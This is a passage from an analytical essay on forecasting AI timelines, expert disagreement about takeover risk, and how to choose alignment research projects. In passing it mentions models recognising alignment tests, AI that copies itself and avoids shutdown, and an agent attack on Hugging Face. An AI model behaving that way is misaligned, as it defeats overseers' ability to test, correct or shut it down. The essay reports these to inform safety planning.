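fifty claims, forty true: (0.8 ÷ 0.6)^40 × (0.2 ÷ 0.4)^10 ≈ 97 times as likely

Fifty experiments can reveal that someone is overconfident, and that person can then correct it. One treaty reveals almost nothing.

The amount of feedback experts get on a question therefore matters more than whether it is technical or strategic, though technical questions usually get more. Whether present training methods will still work on AI more capable than people is a technical question, but nobody has been able to test it, and researchers disagree about it as much as they do about China. Forecasters do get practice on some political questions, such as whether a bill will pass a committee this year, because there are many like it.

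Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he was spreading the disease himself. Alignment researchers have a milder version of this problem. Their feedback is quick and regular, but it may be wrong if a model recognises their tests. Confidence in an alignment method therefore deserves more suspicion than equal confidence in a method for making models better at chess.

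### Months of argument about AI risk

If experts disagree because they haven't heard each other's best arguments, bringing them together should help. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this from June to October 2022 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, the 80 specialists in various global risks estimated a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, while the 89 superforecasters estimated 0.38%.

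Although the organisers rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In line with this explanation, the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long term but not the short term, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

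In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander reported that the two groups had failed to converge. He suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months was too little time to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. The institute's next project, in April and May 2023, dealt only with AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report recruiting 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were very concerned. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

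| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes extinction or permanent collapse by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year by which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
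| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's drop from 25% to 20% overstates the effect of the arguments. Of the six members who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of them doesn't explain the gap either. Both agreed that very capable AI was coming this century and might eventually do great harm, but they disagreed about how quickly the harm would follow. They reasoned from different starting points, and researchers can't settle by experiment which is right. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what has happened to other species when a more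 intelligent one arrived.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Questions about progress in many AI capabilities and about AI's near-term economic effects did even less to separate the two views. Someone who has lost an argument about benchmarks can therefore reasonably keep the same estimate of takeover risk.

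The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the sort of event they had in mind, though it doesn't formally resolve the question about METR. Asking the same 22 people again would be worthwhile.

Scientists who work with their opponents report more change. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed such collaborations and classed about 34% of the answers as reporting a shift in beliefs, 24% as reporting no shift, and the rest as complicated. Those collaborators could often run a study together to see whose prediction held. The AI groups mostly had only arguments, and the organisers had recruited them because they disagreed strongly, so one should expect their beliefs to shift less.

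### Judging which research is worth doing

Choosing between research projects requires both technical knowledge and a view of the future. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how consistently people make these choices and whether AI models can match them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

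Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher picks it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.53  
*p* ≈ 0.62

So even on these generous assumptions, an experienced researcher picks the better proposal about five times in eight.

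Discussion did not improve agreement in general. Baig and colleagues compared researchers' revised scores with those of the pair they had not talked to and found 49% agreement. Agreement rose to 68% only for proposals on which a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion. Strong confidence before the discussion was associated with 59% agreement. Confidence seems to be more informative after somebody has challenged the judgement behind it, although the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons.

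Baig and colleagues built their test from strongly confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that other researchers agree 77% of the time. The best AI model they tried, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60% of the pairs, and nearly all the other models were within the range expected from chance. Because these pairs are unusually clear cases, a funder who has already rejected the weak applications should expect agreement closer to the original 53%.

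Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. These disagreements were easy to fix. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise or how future AIs would behave, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Disagreements of this kind are much harder to resolve, because they depend partly on the researchers' views about timelines and difficulty. Strategic uncertainty therefore also affects judgements that look purely technical.

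The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. This is fair, though many real funding decisions also begin with a quick read. A deeper limitation is that the test uses researchers' preferences as the right answers, and nobody has carried out the 135 projects to see which would have succeeded.

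*IdeaTaste* (2026) doesn't rely only on opinions. It compares more than 90,000 proposals, which six AI models wrote using only the literature up to 2025, with papers that the same research communities published in 2026. The models could take up a community's tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the concrete approaches it pursued. In blinded reviews, experts rated the AI proposals furthest below the real papers on their chance of success. The proposals that no human paper resembled got the worst ratings, which suggests that they weren't simply good ideas the field had overlooked. So for now, people can't hand the choice of alignment research to AI and must use their own rather unreliable judgement.

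### Knowing how AI works and forecasting its progress

Technical experts have a poor record of predicting even technical progress. AI researchers, for example, forecast 2054 for an achievement that took 21 months. Fractionated expertise, which means being skilled at some tasks in a field but not others, is a good explanation. A researcher sees every day what a change to a training run does, but has to wait five years to find out whether a five-year forecast for the whole field was right. The field's progress also depends on investment, computing power and other people's discoveries as much as on anything the researcher works with.

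Skill at forecasting has not been enough to predict AI progress well either. Longterm Wiki reports that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September.

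AI experts and skilled forecasters have thus made the same kind of mistake. Tetlock's simple rule of predicting more of the same would have done better if it had extended the recent growth rate, but worse than anyone if it had assumed that AI would stay at its current level. Applying the rule therefore requires first deciding whether to hold the growth rate or the level constant.

### Forecasts that begin with "if"

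Planning relies heavily on conditional forecasts, such as how likely a takeover would be if a pause lasted a year. Nobody can score such a forecast unless the condition comes true. The Swift panel gave a 19% chance that pacing would delay TED-AI by a year or more. If that is right, there is about an 80% chance that nobody will be able to score forecasts about the effects of such a delay.

It is at least possible to check that conditional forecasts are consistent. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and thinks some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. The participant would lower the estimate to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't:

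0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If the average doesn't equal the original estimate, the forecaster has made a mistake, but numbers that pass this check can still be completely wrong.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what a decision would cause. Alexander's example is a forecast of the economy if the Democrats win an election. They might win because the economy is already bad, in which case a bad economy would follow their victory without their having caused it. Forecasts of the risk given a pause have the same problem, since pauses are more likely in dangerous worlds. A planner wants to know how a pause would change the risk if everything else stayed the same.

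AI may help with this. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, and are much cheaper than a team of superforecasters, who cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A forecaster could separate the effect of an election from its causes by estimating what would happen under every combination of the other relevant circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but feasible for an AI.

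The answers might not be any good. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year ago, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to think AI is still behind top superforecasters on these questions but expect it to improve gradually. The institute is also using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a real pause. Skill at Freeciv might not carry over to real politics, but researchers can at least use the game to test whether AI forecasters can tell a cause from a warning sign.

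For now, AI forecasters are more useful for estimating the chance of pacing than for estimating timelines. They answer ordinary questions well, such as whether Congress will pass a given bill by a given date, but both they and the best human forecasters keep predicting AI progress poorly.

### Whose view to use for which estimate

Experts' views deserve weight on questions where they have had many chances to be wrong and learn from it. This suggests the following starting points for the estimates behind a choice of alignment research.

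| Question | Whose view to start from | How to combine views |
|---|---|---|
| Does a method have a certain flaw in present models? | Researchers who have tested it | Repeat the test instead of taking a vote |
| When will AI reach a given level on tasks with checkable answers? | Recent trends, adjusted by people with a good record on AI | Average, and allow for a shared error |
| Will governments or companies slow down? | Forecasters with a good record on politics | Average, but look for separate camps |
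| Will a method work on AI beyond human level? | Researchers on each side, since nobody has a record | Keep the main views separate |
| Which of several proposals is best? | Several researchers who know that specialty | Score alone, discuss, then average |

Averaging works best when people make different mistakes. If each researcher picks the better proposal 62% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three picks it 68% of the time, and a majority of nine 77%. Researchers who trained together and read the same forums share many of their errors, so a real panel would gain less, and nine copies of one AI model might gain hardly anything.

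Using the same procedure every time also helps. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared human judgement with simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and worse in eight, largely because people are inconsistent from one case to the next. A funder who writes down a probability for each scenario and applies the same probabilities to every proposal gets some of this benefit, even if they are rough.

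An average is much less useful when people fall into two distant camps. The two groups that argued about AI risk ended at 20% and 0.12%. The ordinary average of those numbers is about 10%. Averaging on a scale of multiples, by taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives a very different answer:

20% as odds: 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25  
0.12% as odds: 0.0012 ÷ 0.9988 ≈ 0.0012  
geometric mean: √(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017, or a probability of about 1.7%

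Both methods are respectable, but one gives an answer six times as large as the other. Neither answer reflects what participants typically believed. A planner does better to work out what to do under each view and check whether the decision changes. Sometimes it doesn't, and one participant argued that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying calls for the same policies as a 25% chance. The gap between 2045 and 2450 matters far more to someone choosing a research project, because the later date leaves time for even the slowest theoretical work to produce results.

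## Arguments about which arrival dates to plan for

A planner who has settled on a probability for each arrival date may want to plan for the likeliest one. That can be a mistake, because the same work may do much more good on some dates than on others:

**weight of a date = probability of that date × leverage on that date**

Suppose a researcher gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving around 2035 and a 30% chance of arriving around 2028. She thinks she could lower takeover risk by 1 percentage point if it comes in 2035, and by 3 points if it comes in 2028, when fewer other people will have worked on the problem:

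around 2028: 0.30 × 3 = 0.9 points  
around 2035: 0.50 × 1 = 0.5 points

She should plan mainly for 2028, even though she thinks 2035 is more likely. This conclusion depends heavily on her estimates of leverage, and people who worry about AI risk disagree about whether leverage is greater if AGI arrives early or late.

### The case for early dates

The most common argument for planning for early AGI is that few people will have worked on alignment by then, so each of them matters more. If the benefit of alignment work grows with the logarithm of total effort, an extra unit of work is worth half as much in a field twice the size. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism movement, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10–25% a year. If the field grew by 20% a year, it would be 4.3 times as large after eight years, and an extra unit of work would be worth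 less than a quarter as much as it is now.

That discount is too steep if the growth is uncertain. Suppose the field is equally likely to grow tenfold or not at all. Its average size is 5.5 times today's, which suggests that late work keeps only 18% of its value. But the planner should average the value of the work, which is a tenth in one case and unchanged in the other:

(0.1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.55

So late work keeps more than half its value, nearly all of it from the possibility that other people never take an interest.

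Conditions are also easier to predict for early arrival dates. Someone planning for 2028 can guess which companies will lead and roughly how their models will work. tlevin argues that research aimed at later dates is less valuable for two reasons. More people will be working by then, and the researcher has to speculate about a very different situation. A master's degree loses value only from the extra competition, since its holder can apply it to whatever situation arises. This is a strong argument against detailed plans for 2040, but a weaker one against theory meant to apply to any learning system.

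Another argument is that people who plan for an early date can change course if AGI doesn't arrive by then, while people who plan for a late one can't recover the lost years if it arrives early. For example, 100 researchers might face two equally likely dates, two years and ten years away. If half prepare for each date until the early one passes, and then all prepare for the later one, they spend 100 person-years on the early date and 900 on the later one. If all of them prepare for the early date first, they spend 200 on the early date and 800 on the later one, which doubles their effort on the early date and reduces their effort on the later one by only a ninth.

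This works well for research that divides into pieces, but it fails for a problem that takes ten years of continuous thought, because nobody can start that in year three and finish on time. People sometimes argue more crudely that missing a deadline feels much worse than finishing early. The programme notes for the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* list choosing the plan that minimises regret over the one with the most impact as a common mistake.

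The argument from risk can favor either early or late dates. Many people expect takeover to be more likely if AGI comes soon, and conclude that early dates need the most work. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* explains that this appeals to optimists because, if the overall risk is low, most of it may come from unusually early dates. But someone who thinks disaster is very likely can argue for focusing on late dates, because the worlds that survive are mostly those where AGI arrives late, and effort should go where it has a chance of succeeding.

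Both conclusions can follow from the same model. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover rises along an S-shaped logistic curve as people put in more effort. A little extra effort then changes the risk in proportion to risk × (1 − risk), which is greatest when the risk is 50%. With some invented risks:

| | Risk on early date | Risk on late date | Effect of extra effort, early | Effect of extra effort, late |
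|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 30% | 10% | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Pessimist | 90% | 60% | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The optimist should favour the early date and the pessimist the late one. In this model, a riskier early date offers more leverage than the late one only when the two risks add up to less than 100%, so knowing that early arrival is more dangerous isn't enough to tell which date to favour.

### The case for later dates

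A later date gives people time to build up resources by investing money, training researchers who train others, and using early findings to choose better projects. But the field's resources grow too, and on the logarithmic assumption, waiting does more good only if a person's own resources grow faster. A donor whose savings grow by 7% a year for eight years has 1.7 times as much to give, but if the field has grown 4.3-fold, the gift does only about 40% as much good as it would have done at the start. A student may do more good by waiting, since a few years can turn someone with little to contribute into a capable researcher. Delaney notes that many people in AI safety are still junior.

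Funders may also have more to spend money on. If AI improves slowly after it automates AI research, Forethought expects a longer period in which people can hire AI workers of about human ability. A funder could then employ as many as it could afford, all equally skilled, without recruiting or training anyone. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment already did useful alignment work for about $4 an hour, though only on failures they could measure.

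Understanding of the dangers should also improve. According to Forethought, researchers have analysed some important dangers, including coups that use AI, in depth only in the last few years. Another decade might reveal much better ways to prevent them. Some projects, such as certain international agreements, also require many steps in sequence, so they can't succeed quickly however many people work on them.

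The extra time also has drawbacks. The people now working on AI safety have close ties to the leading companies, and would probably lose influence if governments took over AI development or if it moved to China. A movement can also die out or gradually abandon its aims. And if governments and other funders have spent ten more years on takeover risk, there may be less of that risk left for others to reduce.

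The best date to plan for differs from person to person. Delaney thinks employees of frontier companies and people in key government roles should concentrate on very early dates, and secondary school pupils on later ones, even if they all agree on how likely each date is.

### Forethought's three scenarios

Forethought's note from January 2026 compares three dates by which AI research might be fully automated.

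| Automated by the end of | Who leads | The world by then | Progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Very likely one of today's leading American companies | Much like January 2026, with no binding international agreement on transformative AI | Rapid, mostly through better software |
| 2035 | Probably the United States, possibly China | Used to a decade of AI at the 2026 level or better | Probably slower |
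| 2045 | The United States or China, about equally likely | AI is a normal part of the economy, and the safety field has had almost twenty more years | Probably slower still |

Forethought separates two ways to do good. One is to make takeover less likely, and the other is to improve the future that people get if there is no takeover, for example by preventing a small group from seizing power. Each has its own formula:

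**value of lowering takeover risk = reduction in risk × value of a future without takeover**

**value of improving that future = improvement × chance of avoiding takeover**

Preventing takeover is worth less if the world that survives is likely to become a dictatorship.

Forethought sees reasons why a future without takeover could be better if AGI arrives later, and reasons why it could be worse. If progress is slower, institutions get more warning of wars, coups and pandemics, and more help from AI in dealing with them. But China is more likely to lead if AGI arrives later, which Forethought counts as bad because it expects an authoritarian government to concentrate power. The world would also spend more years in a period when AI can help people make biological weapons but can't yet protect everyone from them.

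### Taylor's and MacAskill's figures

To weigh these reasons, Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill each estimated the value of a future without takeover. They assumed that nearly all the expected value comes from the chance of an almost ideal future, and that reaching one requires four things to go well. Each probability is conditional on no takeover and on everything in the rows above it going well.

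| Chance of | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people in power having good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| People reflecting well on their values and striking good bargains | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
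| **Printed result** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

Taylor's top row shows how she combined the considerations. Extreme concentration means that fewer than 20 people control almost all of the world's resources. She estimated how likely each country is to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody else can resist it, and how likely that is to end in extreme concentration:

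2027: (China 10% × 50%) + (United States 85% × 22%) ≈ 24% risk  
2035: (China 30% × 50%) + (United States 55% × 10%) ≈ 20% risk

Between the two dates, the risk from China triples and the risk from the United States falls by more than two-thirds, so the total risk hardly changes.

Multiplying each of her columns gives the value of the future:

2027: 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 ≈ 0.21  
2035: 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 ≈ 0.27  
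ratio: 0.27 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 1.29

If the two dates are equally likely, planning for 2027 is therefore the better choice only for someone who could cut takeover risk by about 29% more if AGI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035, for example by 1.29 percentage points rather than 1. With MacAskill's figures, the threshold is 54%. His values for these two dates are only about a fifth to a quarter of Taylor's, but the threshold depends on the ratio between the dates, and their ratios differ much less.

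Taylor's result for 2045 contains a mistake. Her four factors multiply to about 0.157, and the table gives 0.14:

0.75 × 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.40 ≈ 0.157

With the printed figure, someone would have to cut risk by 93% more in 2045 than in 2035 to prefer the later date. The corrected figure lowers this threshold to about 75%, but the order of the three dates stays the same, with 2045 last.

The advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes almost entirely from the rows about values and reflection. If those rows were the same for both dates, the advantage would shrink to about 4% on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's. The values and reflection rows are also the hardest to estimate. Taylor calls her numbers for them "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection.

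Forethought calls the note rough and is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. Taylor and MacAskill first expected later dates to be better because early ones seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds largely because they had underestimated how much more likely China is to lead if AGI arrives later. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily rank 2027 first. They consider the numbers less important than the general point that the calculation should include the value of the future.

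Forethought concludes that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably pass the 30–50% threshold and should concentrate on early dates. If AGI comes soon, the field will be short of skilled people, so their work will be especially valuable. But the field will have more money than it can spend well, because nobody can hire and train enough staff in time to use tens of billions of dollars. Forethought therefore thinks funders should plan for dates nearer 2035. Which side of the threshold people fall on is a judgement, because nobody has estimated how much risk a researcher or a grant would remove for each arrival date. The judgement about researchers seems more plausible than the threshold itself.

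For work on improving a future without takeover, Forethought tentatively recommends planning for AGI to arrive around 2045. It expects takeover to be more likely to be avoided if AGI arrives later, because more people will have worked on the problem and progress will probably be slower. It is unsure whether a later arrival would also let people improve the future more. Today's models learn a great deal about human values from human text, and a later kind of AI might not, which is one reason to doubt this view.

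This second kind of work looks more attractive if the future's estimated value is low. Suppose there is a 70% chance of avoiding takeover in 2027. On Taylor's figures, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.0021 to the total, while raising the value of the future by one point adds 0.007, more than three times as much. On MacAskill's figures, raising the value adds sixteen times as much as cutting the risk. But one kind of point may be much harder to gain than the other. A commenter on Forethought's *Broad Timelines* thinks the best argument against focusing on early dates is that much of the work should go into improving the future and that later dates offer more leverage for it. The commenter is inclined to reject both premises.

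### What the November forecasts change

Forethought deliberately left out how likely each scenario is. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that, if there was no substantial slowdown, a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027. That milestone is close to full automation of AI research, so on their view the earliest of the three scenarios is now the most likely.

The relative likelihood of the dates can matter more than the whole calculation above. If 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, Taylor's threshold falls from 1.29 to about 0.65, so someone who could cut risk by 1 point in 2035 would need to cut it by only about 0.65 points in 2027. Someone who thinks 2035 is four times as likely as 2027 would need to cut it by more than 5 points. The view that 2035 is more likely is still respectable. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18* gives Ord's 80% range for transformative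 AI as 3 to 100 years, and Ord said in July that it was probably a decade away.

The forecasts now put a higher probability on the 2027 scenario, but a new project has less time to affect it. In Forethought's view, efforts to prevent takeover had the most leverage on timelines of two to ten years, with direct work doing best at the shorter end and funding at the longer end. The end of 2027 was almost two years away when Forethought published its note, but by December 2026 little more than a year was left. A researcher who needs eighteen months from then to produce a result would finish after 2027, so the higher probability gives them no reason to plan for that date.

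Jurkovic's median date for superintelligence without a slowdown is early 2028. He therefore thinks that if it arrives on the earliest dates, most of the leverage is in gaining more time. He recommends that people without technical skills press AI companies or the state of California for a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. He would turn to the federal government after an incident about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. He still wants some people to work on alignment and control in case superintelligence arrives soon anyway.

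If such a campaign delayed AI from 2027 to 2029, the situation would be quite different from Forethought's 2035 scenario. The safety field would be only a little larger and China would have had little time to catch up, but governments would be paying far more attention. A planner who expects a pause should estimate leverage for that situation separately.

The November forecasts also cast doubt on one benefit of the 2027 scenario, China's low chance of a decisive advantage, which Taylor puts at 10%. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. Such theft might not put China ahead, but the risk of it makes the American lead less secure than Taylor's figure suggests.

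### Whether timelines matter to alignment research at all

In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that most of this debate is irrelevant. He estimated that developers could implement, test and deploy the best existing alignment idea within about 18 months. He thought the true figure was probably under six months but allowed 18 because people underestimate how long projects take. If AGI is further away than that, he argued, researchers should be improving their understanding and looking for better ideas, whether they have ten years or a hundred. For recruitment and training, he put the cut-off at about five years.

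By Wentworth's rule, timelines matter now. He always accepted that timelines as short as 18 months would change what people should do, but when he wrote, most forecasters were very confident that nothing like top-expert-dominating AI would arrive that soon. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that it will arrive before 2028, and so within 18 months of December 2026.

His critics also object to the rule itself. Many ideas are worth developing only on some timelines, so advice to look for better ones doesn't tell a researcher which to pursue. Suppose one idea takes two years to develop and does 1 unit of good if it is ready in time, while a deeper idea takes ten years and does 3 units:

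| Forecast | AGI takes over 2 years | AGI takes over 10 years | Value of quick idea | Value of deep idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Late | 90% | 50% | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Very late | 100% | 95% | 1.0 | 2.85 |

The early forecast favours the quick idea and the late one favours the deep idea, even though both researchers follow Wentworth's advice. A very late forecast leads to the same choice as a late one, which supports his claim that the difference between 30 and 100 years hardly affects anyone's choice. But he mistakenly set the cut-off at the time needed to implement an existing idea, when it should be the time needed to develop the slowest idea worth considering, which may be ten years or more.

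*Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)*, a reply to Wentworth, accepts most of his premises but reaches the opposite conclusion. Its author expected AGI in roughly 5 to 15 years, with a 5% chance of explosive progress within five years, and therefore placed less value on mentoring and on research that requires many years of sequential work. The author preferred to build secure facilities for testing dangerous models, which people would need whenever AGI arrived.

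Readers of Wentworth's post argued that dates also matter because AGI that comes soon will probably resemble today's models, so research on those models will apply to it. Wentworth agreed that this matters but thought people should forecast the design directly, since the design determines the date more than the reverse. One reader replied with the extreme case of humanity losing the ability to make chips, which would delay AGI whatever its design and give researchers time to discover new designs. A long cap on computing power could have a similar effect, so the date is itself some evidence about the design.

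### What a better forecast is worth

Timelines can matter even if more work on forecasting them would not help. In *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated*, Brundage (2022) argued that better forecasts are less useful than they seem, because much of the benefit of forecasting came from showing that AGI this century is a serious possibility, which forecasters had already done.

The example of the two ideas shows how little a planner may gain. Suppose she thinks the early and late forecasts are equally likely to be right:

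quick idea: (0.5 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.7  
deep idea: (0.3 + 1.5) ÷ 2 = 0.9  
learning which forecast is right, then choosing: (0.5 + 1.5) ÷ 2 = 1.0

Without more information, she chooses the deep idea and expects 0.9. Fully resolving a very large disagreement would raise this by only 11%. If she were already 80% confident in the late forecast, resolving it would add about 3%. Real forecasting research is much less conclusive, so an individual researcher should rarely spend months on such research.

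By contrast, 3% of a large funder's $100 million budget is $3 million, which would pay for a good deal of forecasting that everyone else could use for free. But the money is well spent only if the forecasts could change some decisions. A forecast that moves the median arrival date from 2060 to 2050 is unlikely to change any, while one that moves the chance of AGI within three years from 10% to 50% affects almost every project.

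Paying attention to forecasts can also lead people to make worse decisions. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes people who abandon a project because it might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for a faster one that turns out to be worse. They treat the median forecast date for AGI as a deadline, but half the probability lies after that date, and a project often does some good before it peaks.

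A forecast of how quickly AI will change the world after AGI arrives might be more useful than another estimate of the arrival date. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. To make this concrete, she asks how many years of progress at the old human pace fields such as batteries and robotics would make each calendar year once AI could do all their intellectual work. Forethought's case for later dates depends heavily on the assumption that change would be slower if AGI arrived later. If AI automated research in 2027 but change then came slowly, institutions would have time to react and funders would have time to hire AI researchers. Planning for an early date would then no longer mean giving up on projects that take several years.

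## Which kinds of alignment research gain and lose

Many people in the field expect AGI soon and also expect alignment to be hard. The first expectation favours research that finishes quickly and the second favours deeper research, so they have to weigh speed against depth. The chance of a pause also affects which they should choose. A comparison of two hypothetical projects shows how the three estimates combine.

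### Two projects that finish a year apart

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Project A improves a training method that companies already use. Project B works on a deeper problem and takes a year longer. Alignment is either moderately hard or very hard, and *d* is the probability that it is very hard.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Ready by the end of | 2027 | 2028 |
| Cut in takeover risk if alignment is moderately hard | 2 points | 1 point |
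| Cut in takeover risk if alignment is very hard | 0 points | 4 points |
| Chance that TED-AI has not arrived by then, without pacing | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The same chance, allowing for pacing | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A single project would hardly cut takeover risk by whole percentage points, but the choice depends only on the ratios. The 0.5 is in the middle of the AI Futures Project's November range. The 0.2 and 0.4 are the figures from which Oscar infers, in his commentary on the Swift Centre forecast, that pacing roughly doubles the value of medium-term work. The 0.6 is an assumption.

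A project's value is the chance that it is ready in time multiplied by the good it does on average. Without pacing:

A: 0.5 × 2(1 − *d*) = 1 − *d*  
B: 0.2 × [1(1 − *d*) + 4*d*] = 0.2 + 0.6*d*

B is worth more when *d* is above 1/2. Allowing for pacing:

A: 0.6 × 2(1 − *d*) = 1.2 − 1.2*d*  
B: 0.4 × [1(1 − *d*) + 4*d*] = 0.4 + 1.2*d*

B is now worth more when *d* is above 1/3.

| Probability that alignment is very hard | A, no pacing | B, no pacing | A, allowing for pacing | B, allowing for pacing |
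|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 1.12 |

For someone who puts *d* at 40%, allowing for pacing changes the better choice from A to B. A is better at 20% and B is better at 60%, with or without that allowance, so people with those views can choose without estimating the odds of a pause.

Pacing doubles B's value only because B was so unlikely to be ready in time. For someone who already gives an 80% chance that TED-AI won't arrive by the end of 2028, pacing can raise that chance to 100% at most, which increases B's value by a quarter. The odds of a pause therefore matter most to people with short timelines.

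Delays to the project itself also matter a lot. If B runs late and its chance of being ready without pacing falls from 0.2 to 0.1, B is the better choice only if *d* is above 0.69.

Dangerous worlds tend to pause more often, which helps B. Suppose B has a 0.5 chance of being ready if alignment is very hard and 0.3 if it is moderately hard, while A has a 0.55 chance if it is moderately hard. The threshold with pacing then falls from 0.33 to 0.29.

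The example leaves out the worst case, in which alignment takes decades of work that has to happen in sequence. Neither project would help then, and a researcher who thinks this likely should probably work on making a long pause possible.

### What unfinished research is worth

So far B counts for nothing if TED-AI arrives first. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, disputes that assumption. He argues that people can direct AI researchers along a line of work only as well as they understand it themselves, so partial progress is valuable even on problems that people alone would need decades to solve. He has in mind mainly agent foundations, the theory of what goals and decisions are, because interpretability and control may be useful soon anyway. If B keeps a quarter of its value when it is unfinished, then without pacing:

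B: [0.2 + (0.8 × 0.25)] × (1 + 3*d*) = 0.4 + 1.2*d*  
B is worth more than A when *d* is above 0.27

This lowers the threshold by more than pacing did, but the quarter is a guess. If A also keeps a quarter of its value when it is late, the threshold changes to 0.35.

In the comments on Nesov's post, a researcher writing as Charbel-Raphaël estimates that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. If B keeps only a tenth of its value when unfinished, the threshold is 0.39, still well below 1/2. He also objects that time spent on theory is time not spent on present systems or on policy. The example already accounts for this by comparing B with A. His most serious objection is that the theory may point in the wrong direction, and handing it to AIs could then entrench bad ideas. Unfinished work would then do harm, and B would need a higher *d* than it did at the start.

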